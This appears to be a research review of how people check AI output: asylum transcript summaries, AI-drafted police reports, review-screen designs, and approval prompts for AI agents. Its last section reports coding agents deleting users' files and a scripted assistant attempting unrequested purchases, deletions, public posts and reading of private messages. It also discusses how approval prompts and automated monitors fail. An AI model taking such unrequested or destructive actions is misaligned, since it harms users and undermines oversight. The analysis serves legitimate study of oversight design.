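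The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a pilot of Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that condenses transcripts for officials. The tool uses GPT-4o, according to *Digital Privacy*, a page by the British campaign group Open Rights Group. A minister told Parliament that officials who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a gain of 32% (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Those figures imply that the review took roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

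An official who read the whole transcript as closely as before, as well as the summary, would have taken longer. Some of the time saved may come from reading faster because the summary shows what to expect. The rest must come from skipping parts of the transcript or reading them less closely, which is also how an official would miss an error in the summary.

According to the Home Office's *Asylum*, another parliamentary answer, technical specialists in the pilot reviewed every summary for accuracy before anyone used it and removed 9% because the text was inaccurate or lacked information. The cases whose summaries were removed went ahead in the ordinary way. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in them.

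The 9% is the share of summaries that the specialists found faulty, so the true error rate was higher if they missed any. For example, if they missed one faulty summary in five, about 11% of all summaries were faulty, as were about 2.5% of those that reached officials. The officials' own ability to catch errors went largely untested, because the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries they found. The 23% is a share of users and measures how they felt. Neither figure measures how often reviewers missed errors. Johari (2026), a legal commentator, cites both as evidence that summaries diverge from interviews, but only the 9% supports that.

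An average error rate can also hide which cases have the most errors. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the department knows how the errors are distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. If one interview in five went through an interpreter working in a language that transcribes badly, and 25% of those summaries were faulty compared with 5% of the others, the overall rate would still be 9%.

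The Home Office put the tool into full use in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group. If specialists no longer check every summary, about 90 in every 1,000 would reach officials with a fault that the pilot's checks would have caught. If officials missed 40% of these, 36 decisions would rest partly on a faulty account. That miss rate is only illustrative, and the faults might not change the outcome of most of these decisions. Checking every summary against its transcript would use up much of the time the tool saves, so the department has a reason to stop doing so.

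In April 2026, Norris gave Parliament the department's assurance that the tool is only an aid and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. This does not address critics' concern about what those officials read. Johari objects that the software replaces the applicant's account with new text, without showing which passage of the transcript each statement comes from or where the text differs from the transcript. Officials can open the transcript, but they have to know that something is wrong before they know where to look.

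Only the applicant could immediately spot a false or missing statement, but applicants are not among the reviewers. The Home Office does not tell them when it uses these tools in their cases, according to *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a page from SOAS, a London university. An applicant whose claim fails can challenge the reasons in the decision, but is unlikely to guess that a sentence in it came from a summariser's mistake. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation by the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration and for remedies for the people affected. Showing applicants the summary before the decision would cost less than employing specialists to check each one, though many applicants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check it.

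### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police report can lead to a charge, and the officer who signs it may have to defend it in court. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to write the report's narrative. The officer fills in details where the draft has bracketed gaps, edits the text, and signs a statement. In Axon's standard wording, officers confirm that they have reviewed the report, believe it accurately reflects their recollection, and are willing to testify to it.

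That statement makes the officer's memory the standard for the report, but Spearing and colleagues found in an experiment with AI-generated police reports that a faulty draft can distort memory. An officer who reads a mistake in the draft before trying to recall the event could sign in good faith that the report matches their recollection. Writing a few lines from memory before opening the draft would give the officer something independent to compare it with.

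The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One did not keep the first draft once the officer had finished with it. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid creating more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. California has since required its police to keep the first draft. Where a department does not keep it, a defence lawyer who finds a false sentence in a report cannot establish whether the officer wrote it or failed to remove it. The difference matters in court because an officer who wrote the sentence may be a dishonest or mistaken witness, while one who failed to remove it may have read the draft carelessly.

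Reports of errors are anecdotal. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI, and mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing such software when a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. Both mistakes were easy to recognise once someone looked, but a reviewer would be less likely to notice a remark attributed to the wrong speaker or a question turned into an admission.

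*No man's hand* (Adams et al., 2024), a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that AI drafting did not make officers write reports any faster. The trial did not measure accuracy. Officers may have used the time they saved on typing to check the draft, which would be encouraging evidence about sign-off, but they may also have used it to fill in gaps and navigate the software. Axon lets departments deliberately insert errors into drafts, which an officer has to remove before filing.

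Police reports should be easier to audit than most records, because an auditor can play the recording and compare it with the text. This comparison would show how many signed reports are wrong. A department would also need the first drafts to find out how many of the software's mistakes officers catch.

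## Can the review screen be designed to make people check?

The police officer signs and the doctor clicks "send" on a screen, and its designer can change what they see or do before they approve. If people weigh the effort of checking against the chance of finding an error, the screen's design could affect both. A warning is meant to raise the reviewer's estimate of how likely an error is, and a link to the source makes checking easier. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, requires some of the effort of checking. Planted errors, known mistakes inserted to test the reviewer, make errors more common.

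*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and separates three things that a design might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. Many results are therefore ambiguous, because people who accept fewer wrong answers may be checking better or just rejecting more answers overall. Telling which requires also knowing how many correct answers they accepted.

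### Warnings that appear on every item

The simplest design is a fixed line of text such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three fictional patients whose symptoms fitted two conditions, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other condition. Students could then change their diagnosis, and did so 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

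The warning did not noticeably change how much the advice influenced students, but the experiment's margin of error is wide, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The students also ignored most of the advice, which left little influence for a warning to reduce. Both diagnoses were defensible, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The result therefore does not show whether the warning would help a reviewer find an error.

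*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people recruited online answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question without help, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, with the most uncertain words highlighted, or in an "implicit" form that gave the reasoning but left them to work out the answer.

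| Version of the advice (logic questions) | Kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 66% |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Implicit answer | 63% | 58% |

The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the overall balance between good and bad reliance, and it added hardly any time. But the improvement appeared only on the logic questions, and about two of the study's 36 such comparisons would be expected to pass the usual statistical test by luck. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the designs they reviewed.

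One likely reason is that a warning on every item does not help a reviewer decide which one to check. A clerk with forty letters to approve cannot recheck all of them, and the warning on the faulty letter is the same as on the other thirty-nine. Blanchard and colleagues found it more promising to describe where a particular system tends to fail, which helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. The family doctors who used ambient scribes had learned from experience that the software got physical examinations wrong. A designer could put that information beside the examination section so that new users would not have to discover it themselves.

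### A traffic light for each item

Qazi and colleagues tested a warning that varied from case to case. Their trial included 72 doctors, all with at least ten hours of training in using AI models. Each doctor assessed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues when they opened the recommendation panel. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. Below it, each recommendation had a percentage rating and a coloured light, which the researchers derived from the average of three AI models from different families. According to a copy of the trial's registration published by Syfrah (2026), the light was red when the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange when it was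 at least that high but under 100%, and green only at 100%, though even green came with a caution.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The final diagnosis made up much of the score, because the registered scoring scheme gave it up to 18 points and most other items a point or less. In the same team's earlier trial, faulty recommendations lowered scores by 14 points on average, so the cues may recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. If the 7.6 points is an average over all six patients and the cues helped only on the three faulty recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points.

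The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The coloured light seems more likely, because the benchmark notice probably made ChatGPT look more reliable than it was in the trial, where half of its recommendations were wrong.

The light may also have caught errors more easily than it would in a hospital. Researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so there was no particular reason to expect other AI models to agree with them. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake on their own, and then the light would be green when it should be red.

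In real use, errors are also less common than one in two. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of faulty recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If 50 out of 100 recommendations are faulty, it turns red 45 times, and 5 of those are false alarms. If 50 out of 1,000 are faulty, it turns red 135 times, and 95 of those are false alarms. When about seven in ten red lights are false alarms, reviewers may start to ignore them.

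### When the cue is wrong

In Lyell's prescribing experiment, students missed far more unsafe medicines with faulty warnings than with no warnings. A green light on a faulty draft could do similar harm, because it gives the reviewer a reason to think the draft has already been checked.

The opposite mistake, showing a red light on a sound draft, also does harm. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds* describes an experiment with 2,159 participants in which ChatGPT's fact checks could make people trust accurate news less. In an office, false alarms would lead reviewers to rewrite good letters or hold up records that were ready to file.

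People can learn to correct for a misleading cue if they find out when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI system's confidence in each answer, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The system was overconfident for some people and underconfident for others. For a third group the signal was reversed, so higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Participants improved steadily in every condition, even the reversed one.

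A doctor who approves discharge summaries rarely gets this kind of feedback. If a wrong diagnosis goes out under a green light, the doctor may never hear about it and so never learn to distrust the light. A hospital would have to supply the feedback, for example by auditing a sample of approved summaries and showing each doctor the results.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act on a first impression. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). For each meal they were shown, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation or its confidence level. Others saw it only on request, after making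 their own choice, or after a delay.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of the people shown its suggestion from the start followed it, compared with 48% of those in the forcing designs. With forcing, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

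Across all meals, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong, 57% of people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient, compared with 56% of those who saw suggestions immediately and 42% of those without AI. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong but barely changed the overall result, it must have hurt roughly as much when the AI was right, presumably because people rejected good suggestions. Forcing is therefore more useful when a wrong output does much more harm than delaying or rewriting a good one.

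The forcing designs also worked better for participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work. Those participants followed the wrong suggestion 57% of the time, down from 77%. For the others the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses a review screen by staff preference could easily end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

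Later experiments have produced weaker results. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone had to record an answer before seeing the AI's, which is already a form of cognitive forcing. Yet 56% of the people who had the right answer gave it up when they saw plain advice that was wrong. Some of the family doctors described earlier, who chose a drug before seeing computer advice, also gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

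On the jar task, if any movement towards the advice counts as using it, implicit answers raised the share of people who resisted harmful advice from 15% to 43%, but lowered the share who used helpful advice from 91% to 67%. They also took more effort. People spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those who saw it plainly. At these rates, if the advice differed from the person's own estimate in 100 cases and was helpful in 95 of them, implicit answers would prevent about one use of bad advice and lose about 23 uses of good advice.

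### Forcing functions for written drafts

Reviewing a document differs from choosing an ingredient because the reviewer has to judge several hundred words at once. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing on document review with 214 people. Participants reviewed five pieces of AI writing, including a summary of a news article and a tidied set of council minutes. Each came with a plan listing the steps the AI had taken. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

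After reading the plan and draft, participants rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that considered "what if" questions accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but none of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the control group. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful. The designs did not noticeably increase participants' reported workload.

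Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, but its results are hard to interpret. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, yet its adjusted odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. Drafts with errors show the same reversal, with lower raw accuracy than sound drafts but higher adjusted odds. The reported odds may be the odds of a mistake rather than of accurate feedback. If so, the adjusted analysis favours the assumptions question over the control, but the published figures do not settle this.

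The timing may explain the weak effect. Buçinca's participants had to think, ask or wait before they saw the AI's suggestion, while Ghosh's had already read the draft and given an opinion on it. The questions were also about the AI's plan, and someone can think carefully about a plan without checking the draft against its source.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied forcing designs, such as asking people to read first, to highlight, or to form their own answer, when the AI's text contained invented content. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give AI models in decisions, cites this experiment as evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A person who has to answer a question before every approval may soon answer without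 thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs.

For records, a more promising version might ask the reviewer for one specific fact. A doctor could enter a patient's current dose before seeing the draft, and the software could then show any mismatch. The doctor would not have to spot the discrepancy unaided, which people tend to fail to do when they look at the evidence without taking it in. Each fact would take a few seconds to enter, and the check would catch errors only in the facts the designer thought to ask about.

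### Explanations and links to sources

A designer can try to make checking easier instead of making people work harder. One way is to explain the AI's answer, though Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can make people accept an AI system's wrong answers more often. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues compared explanations with links to sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an AI's answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

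| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was wrong | Agreed when it was right | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 1.39 |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, though they spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer. When an explanation was added to the sources, most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared. The rates of agreement with wrong answers are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so they shouldn't be taken as typical.

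On these figures, showing sources produces more correct final answers than showing explanations only if the AI is wrong more than about 25% of the time. Below that rate, the extra trust that explanations create does more good than harm on average. But if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, sources become the better choice once the AI is wrong about 3% of the time.

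Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click any of the links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and did not click. Some of this gap may come from differences between people who click and people who don't. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, whereas AI products sometimes cite pages that do not support the claim or do not exist.

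Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it did not (83.3%). In the Brazil question, for example, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of roughly half. Only three of the questions had such a contradiction, but the finding fits Bainbridge's advice that systems should fail obviously.

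In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations raised people's confidence in the AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Experts seem to benefit more, but the reason is less clear than it appears. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI, while others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis presented either as a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer.

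When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the brief answer 30.6% of the time. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, at least compared with a brief answer. The step-by-step version did better partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when told to reason step by step (80% of cases right instead of 75%), and partly because radiologists sometimes followed its correct diagnoses more often. When the researchers kept only cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

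The ranked list was the worst format for catching errors. When the first diagnosis on the list and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses not on it. The wrong diagnoses came from a handful of cases, which differed between formats, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, adding alternatives to encourage doubt could have the opposite effect.

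An explanation helps most when the reader can check it against the evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, and people were willing to give up some of their pay for an AI whose explanations were easier to follow. These findings favour showing the original sentence from the notes beside each claim in a discharge summary over adding a paragraph about why the summary is sound. If the doctors in the children's hospital trial had seen "MS" next to the software's expansion of it, they might have corrected more of the abbreviation errors.

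### Wording that expresses doubt

A screen can also show that the model is unsure, through phrases such as "I'm not certain", a percentage, or highlighted words. Highlighting helped participants in Bo and colleagues' study keep their own correct answers on the logic questions, but they also took longer and rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it as plain text. They gained more confidence after following bad advice or rejecting good advice than after making the right choice.

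Part of the problem may be that the software highlighted words the model had found hard to predict. A model can be unsure whether to write "large" or "big" while being wrong about the number that follows. Reviewers who take highlights to mark doubtful facts would then check the wrong words, and might treat unmarked ones as safe. Other researchers have found that highlighting reduces over-reliance in information search, so it may work better when it marks facts that people can look up.

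People do not always check an AI's answer when the AI expresses uncertainty. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on expressions of uncertainty in AI search in which participants rarely clicked on the source links. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. A reviewer who sees a percentage still doesn't know what exactly might be wrong.

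Expressions of doubt also have to match the model's chance of being wrong. A model that hedges every sentence is no more useful than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. They also report that explicitly saying that no source data exist can change what people do, but they think companies' AI advisors are unlikely to volunteer this. In a clinical note, "the recording contains no information about allergies" would be more useful than an unexplained blank, because the doctor would know what to ask.

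### Planted errors

Airports use planted errors to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software explains that it was a test, and if the screener lets it pass, the software reports the miss. The airport can then measure each screener's performance, the screener gets immediate feedback, and weapons appear on the screen much more often than they do in passengers' luggage.

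Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports, can insert deliberate errors into them. These prevent an officer from filing an untouched draft, but an officer who has found the planted error may stop looking for others.

An organisation can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose an office plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If they also catch 12 real errors in the same batch, it probably contained about 20 (12 ÷ 0.60), and about eight of them went out. With only 50 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% miss rate would run from about 26% to 55%.

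The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. In the children's hospital trial, doctors missed about one in five invented symptoms but most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. If a hospital's doctors performed the same way and it planted only invented symptoms, it would conclude that they missed about one error in five, even though they missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. It would need to plant each type of error that its software makes. Omissions are the hardest to imitate because doctors have to notice that a sentence is missing.

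Yin and colleagues' proof and Epping's field experiment, both described earlier, give some reason to think planting errors makes people more careful. The studies by Ghosh, Qazi and their colleagues also inserted errors into AI text, but used them to measure who noticed, so their results do not show whether regular planting would keep reviewers alert.

Planting errors in police reports has a further risk, because a false detail in a draft can distort the officer's memory. An officer who missed a planted sentence about the colour of a suspect's jacket might later remember the wrong colour. A wrong case number or an impossible date would be safer, but it would test only whether the officer reads the form, not whether they check the account of the incident. If a department plants errors in the account, the software should point them out as soon as the officer tries to file, and keep a log of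 them that defence lawyers can see.

### Labels for readers

Many organisations label machine-written text for recipients. Without a label, readers often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. Hu and colleagues describe one study in which patients could not distinguish AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages, and another in which members of the public identified the author correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

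The largest test of disclosure in their review, by Cavalier and colleagues, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee. The researchers wrote three fictional patient messages of low, medium and high seriousness. Physicians wrote one set of replies, and an AI model drafted another, which two physicians reviewed and lightly edited. Respondents preferred the AI replies at every level of seriousness, whether or not they knew AI was involved. Telling them made them slightly less satisfied, and they preferred the shortest disclosure statement.

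A hospital can therefore probably disclose its use of AI without upsetting many patients, at least when the replies are good. But the survey measured satisfaction, and physicians had already checked the replies, so it cannot show whether a patient who reads "AI-generated, not reviewed" would catch a wrong dose. A shorter statement also leaves less room to explain what nobody has checked.

The evidence that labels protect readers from errors is weak. Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. A patient who distrusts a reply still has to know enough medicine to find the mistake, or ask someone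 who does.

A label is more useful to someone who can act on it. If a discharge summary is marked "not reviewed", the next doctor knows to open the notes before changing a treatment, and an auditor knows which records to sample first. This works only if the label is accurate. At UC San Diego, a drafted reply contained the words "reviewed and edited" before any physician had done either. Software should add such a statement only after the reviewer has done something that requires reading the text, such as confirming a dose against the chart.

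Labels are also easily lost. If a doctor pastes a paragraph from a labelled summary into an unlabelled letter, the family doctor who receives the letter cannot tell that a machine wrote that paragraph.

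## Does asking people to approve each action of an AI agent work?

An AI agent is a model that can operate other software. It can send an e-mail, delete a file or submit a form itself, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has read a draft. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt. The program running the model checks each step the model requests against a list of rules, then either carries it out immediately or waits for the user to allow or refuse it. The program returns the result to the model, which requests its next step. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

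Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products. They argue that people have to stay involved because a request such as "fix this bug" does not specify which side effects the user would accept. But they note that one ordinary programming task can trigger dozens of prompts.

An approval prompt usually shows the agent's next step but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense script and offered the option to allow the script's file-editing command from then on without asking. A user who chose that option to finish the one-word change could have given the agent permission to edit many other files. Short commands can be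 just as hard to judge, because an instruction to run a file called "setup" looks routine whatever the file contains.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a 97% acceptance rate.

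A high approval rate alone does not prove that people approve carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. One user refuses all 20, plus 50 harmless requests that were not what they wanted. Another refuses 70 requests at random, which stops only one or two of the harmful ones. Both approve 93% of all requests, but the first approves none of the harmful ones and the second approves about 93% of them. Similarly, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

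Anthropic also compared requests to approve individual actions with plans, which Claude Code presents for approval before it starts a larger piece of work. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people think harder about plans, but it could also arise because users may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach, and once they accept one, most of the commands that follow simply carry it out.

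The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

To measure how often people miss dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was testing. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

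The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less reason to read carefully than developers protecting their own files. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall over the session looks like approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison. But the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so even if the practice setting caused half of those misses, developers would still approve more than four in ten.

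The automated check is a second AI model that judges each request before it runs. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having them review the commands that passed the check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from real use also favours the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

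### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent deleting personal documents. The rest described possible attacks or software weaknesses. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

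The researchers judged that the user's part in approving actions contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 reports, the user had turned on a setting that lets the agent act without asking, known as "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems.

Experiments on approval prompts cannot measure the weakness seen in the larger group, because these users had given up on the prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, since people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret tend to allow everything. A prompt that catches more errors but takes longer to read could therefore make things worse if it leads more people to switch prompts off.

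The 36% is a share of the failures that people publicised, so it does not measure how often approval fails. Someone who reads a prompt and refuses a dangerous command has little reason to post about it on a public forum. Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved harm that the user could not undo.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the user's decisions to the end of the task. Their software, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to open something the existing rules do not cover, such as a file containing a password. In eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

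A person can skim a list of finished changes too, but deciding once whether to keep the result is more like approving a plan than approving a hundred commands. Reviewing finished changes suits files on the user's own computer, where unwanted changes can be discarded. A sent e-mail or submitted form can't be undone this way, so someone or something has to decide beforehand whether the agent should go ahead.

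### A simulated day with an assistant

Most of this evidence comes from programming, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an assistant as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The assistant and its 18 actions were scripted.

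Eleven of the actions were needed for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride and replying to a dinner invitation. The other seven went beyond the request. The assistant tried to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

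Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they allowed or denied every action. In the second, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance, and the software asked only about those the model had flagged. In the third, participants set a standing rule before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The choices for each rule were "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". The prompts described the actions in the same plain words in all three designs.

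| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than asking people to approve every action did, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked a smaller share than review by a model did, by 14.5 points, but that difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

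Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me first", 16 to "never" and 10 to "do it automatically". An "ask me first" rule leaves the decision to a later prompt. In this group, the assistant attempted 245 unrequested actions. The rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and turned 199 into prompts, of which participants approved 133.

The rules themselves reduced protection only slightly; the shortfall came from how readily people approved the actions they were asked about. If these participants had refused prompted actions as often as the people who decided on everything, they would have refused about 119 of the 199. Adding the 31 that the rules blocked gives 150 out of 245, or 61%, about the same as when people decided on every action.

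Why they did so is less clear. Cautious people who chose "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive. This can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in this group, including those the rules handled, compared with 40% in the first. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was similar, at 25 points, among the first wave of participants.

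Choosing "ask" was reasonable for most categories, because participants did not know what the assistant would do and a "never" rule could stop something they needed. The "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Private information was the exception, because both actions in that category were unrequested and "never" would not have blocked anything participants needed. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they approved the reading of private messages 17 times out of 23.

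Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is a fairly harmless way to help. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions.

Some approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted what participants had said earlier. Before the day began, everyone had answered questions about whether an assistant should do certain kinds of things without permission. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the specific action, or they may have just gone along with it.

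The second design shows that asking about the right actions is not enough. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions and only three of the necessary ones, but people still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also the airport ride and two deletions that the user wanted.

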